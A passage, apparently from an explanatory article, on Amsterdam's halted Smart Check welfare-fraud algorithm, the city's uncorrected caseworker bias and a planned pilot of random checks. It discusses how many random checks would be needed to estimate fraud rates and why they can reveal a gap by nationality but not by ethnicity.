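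Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping the pilot, the city was also choosing to go back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged some groups more often, and nobody had corrected for this as they had by reweighting the model. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

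Groot Wassink announced a different kind of pilot in a mid-2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. Staff would continue to check cases that had raised suspicion but would also check some at random, to learn whether bias plays a role. Like the random tax audits in the United States, these random checks produce outcomes for people whom nobody suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked. The city would need many of them, because if 3% of cases involve fraud, 1,000 random checks would find about 30. That is enough to put the overall rate between roughly 2% and 4% but too few to compare groups. According to the letter, the city does not ask applicants about their origin or record it, so the checks could reveal a gap by nationality but not one between Dutch citizens of different ethnic backgrounds.
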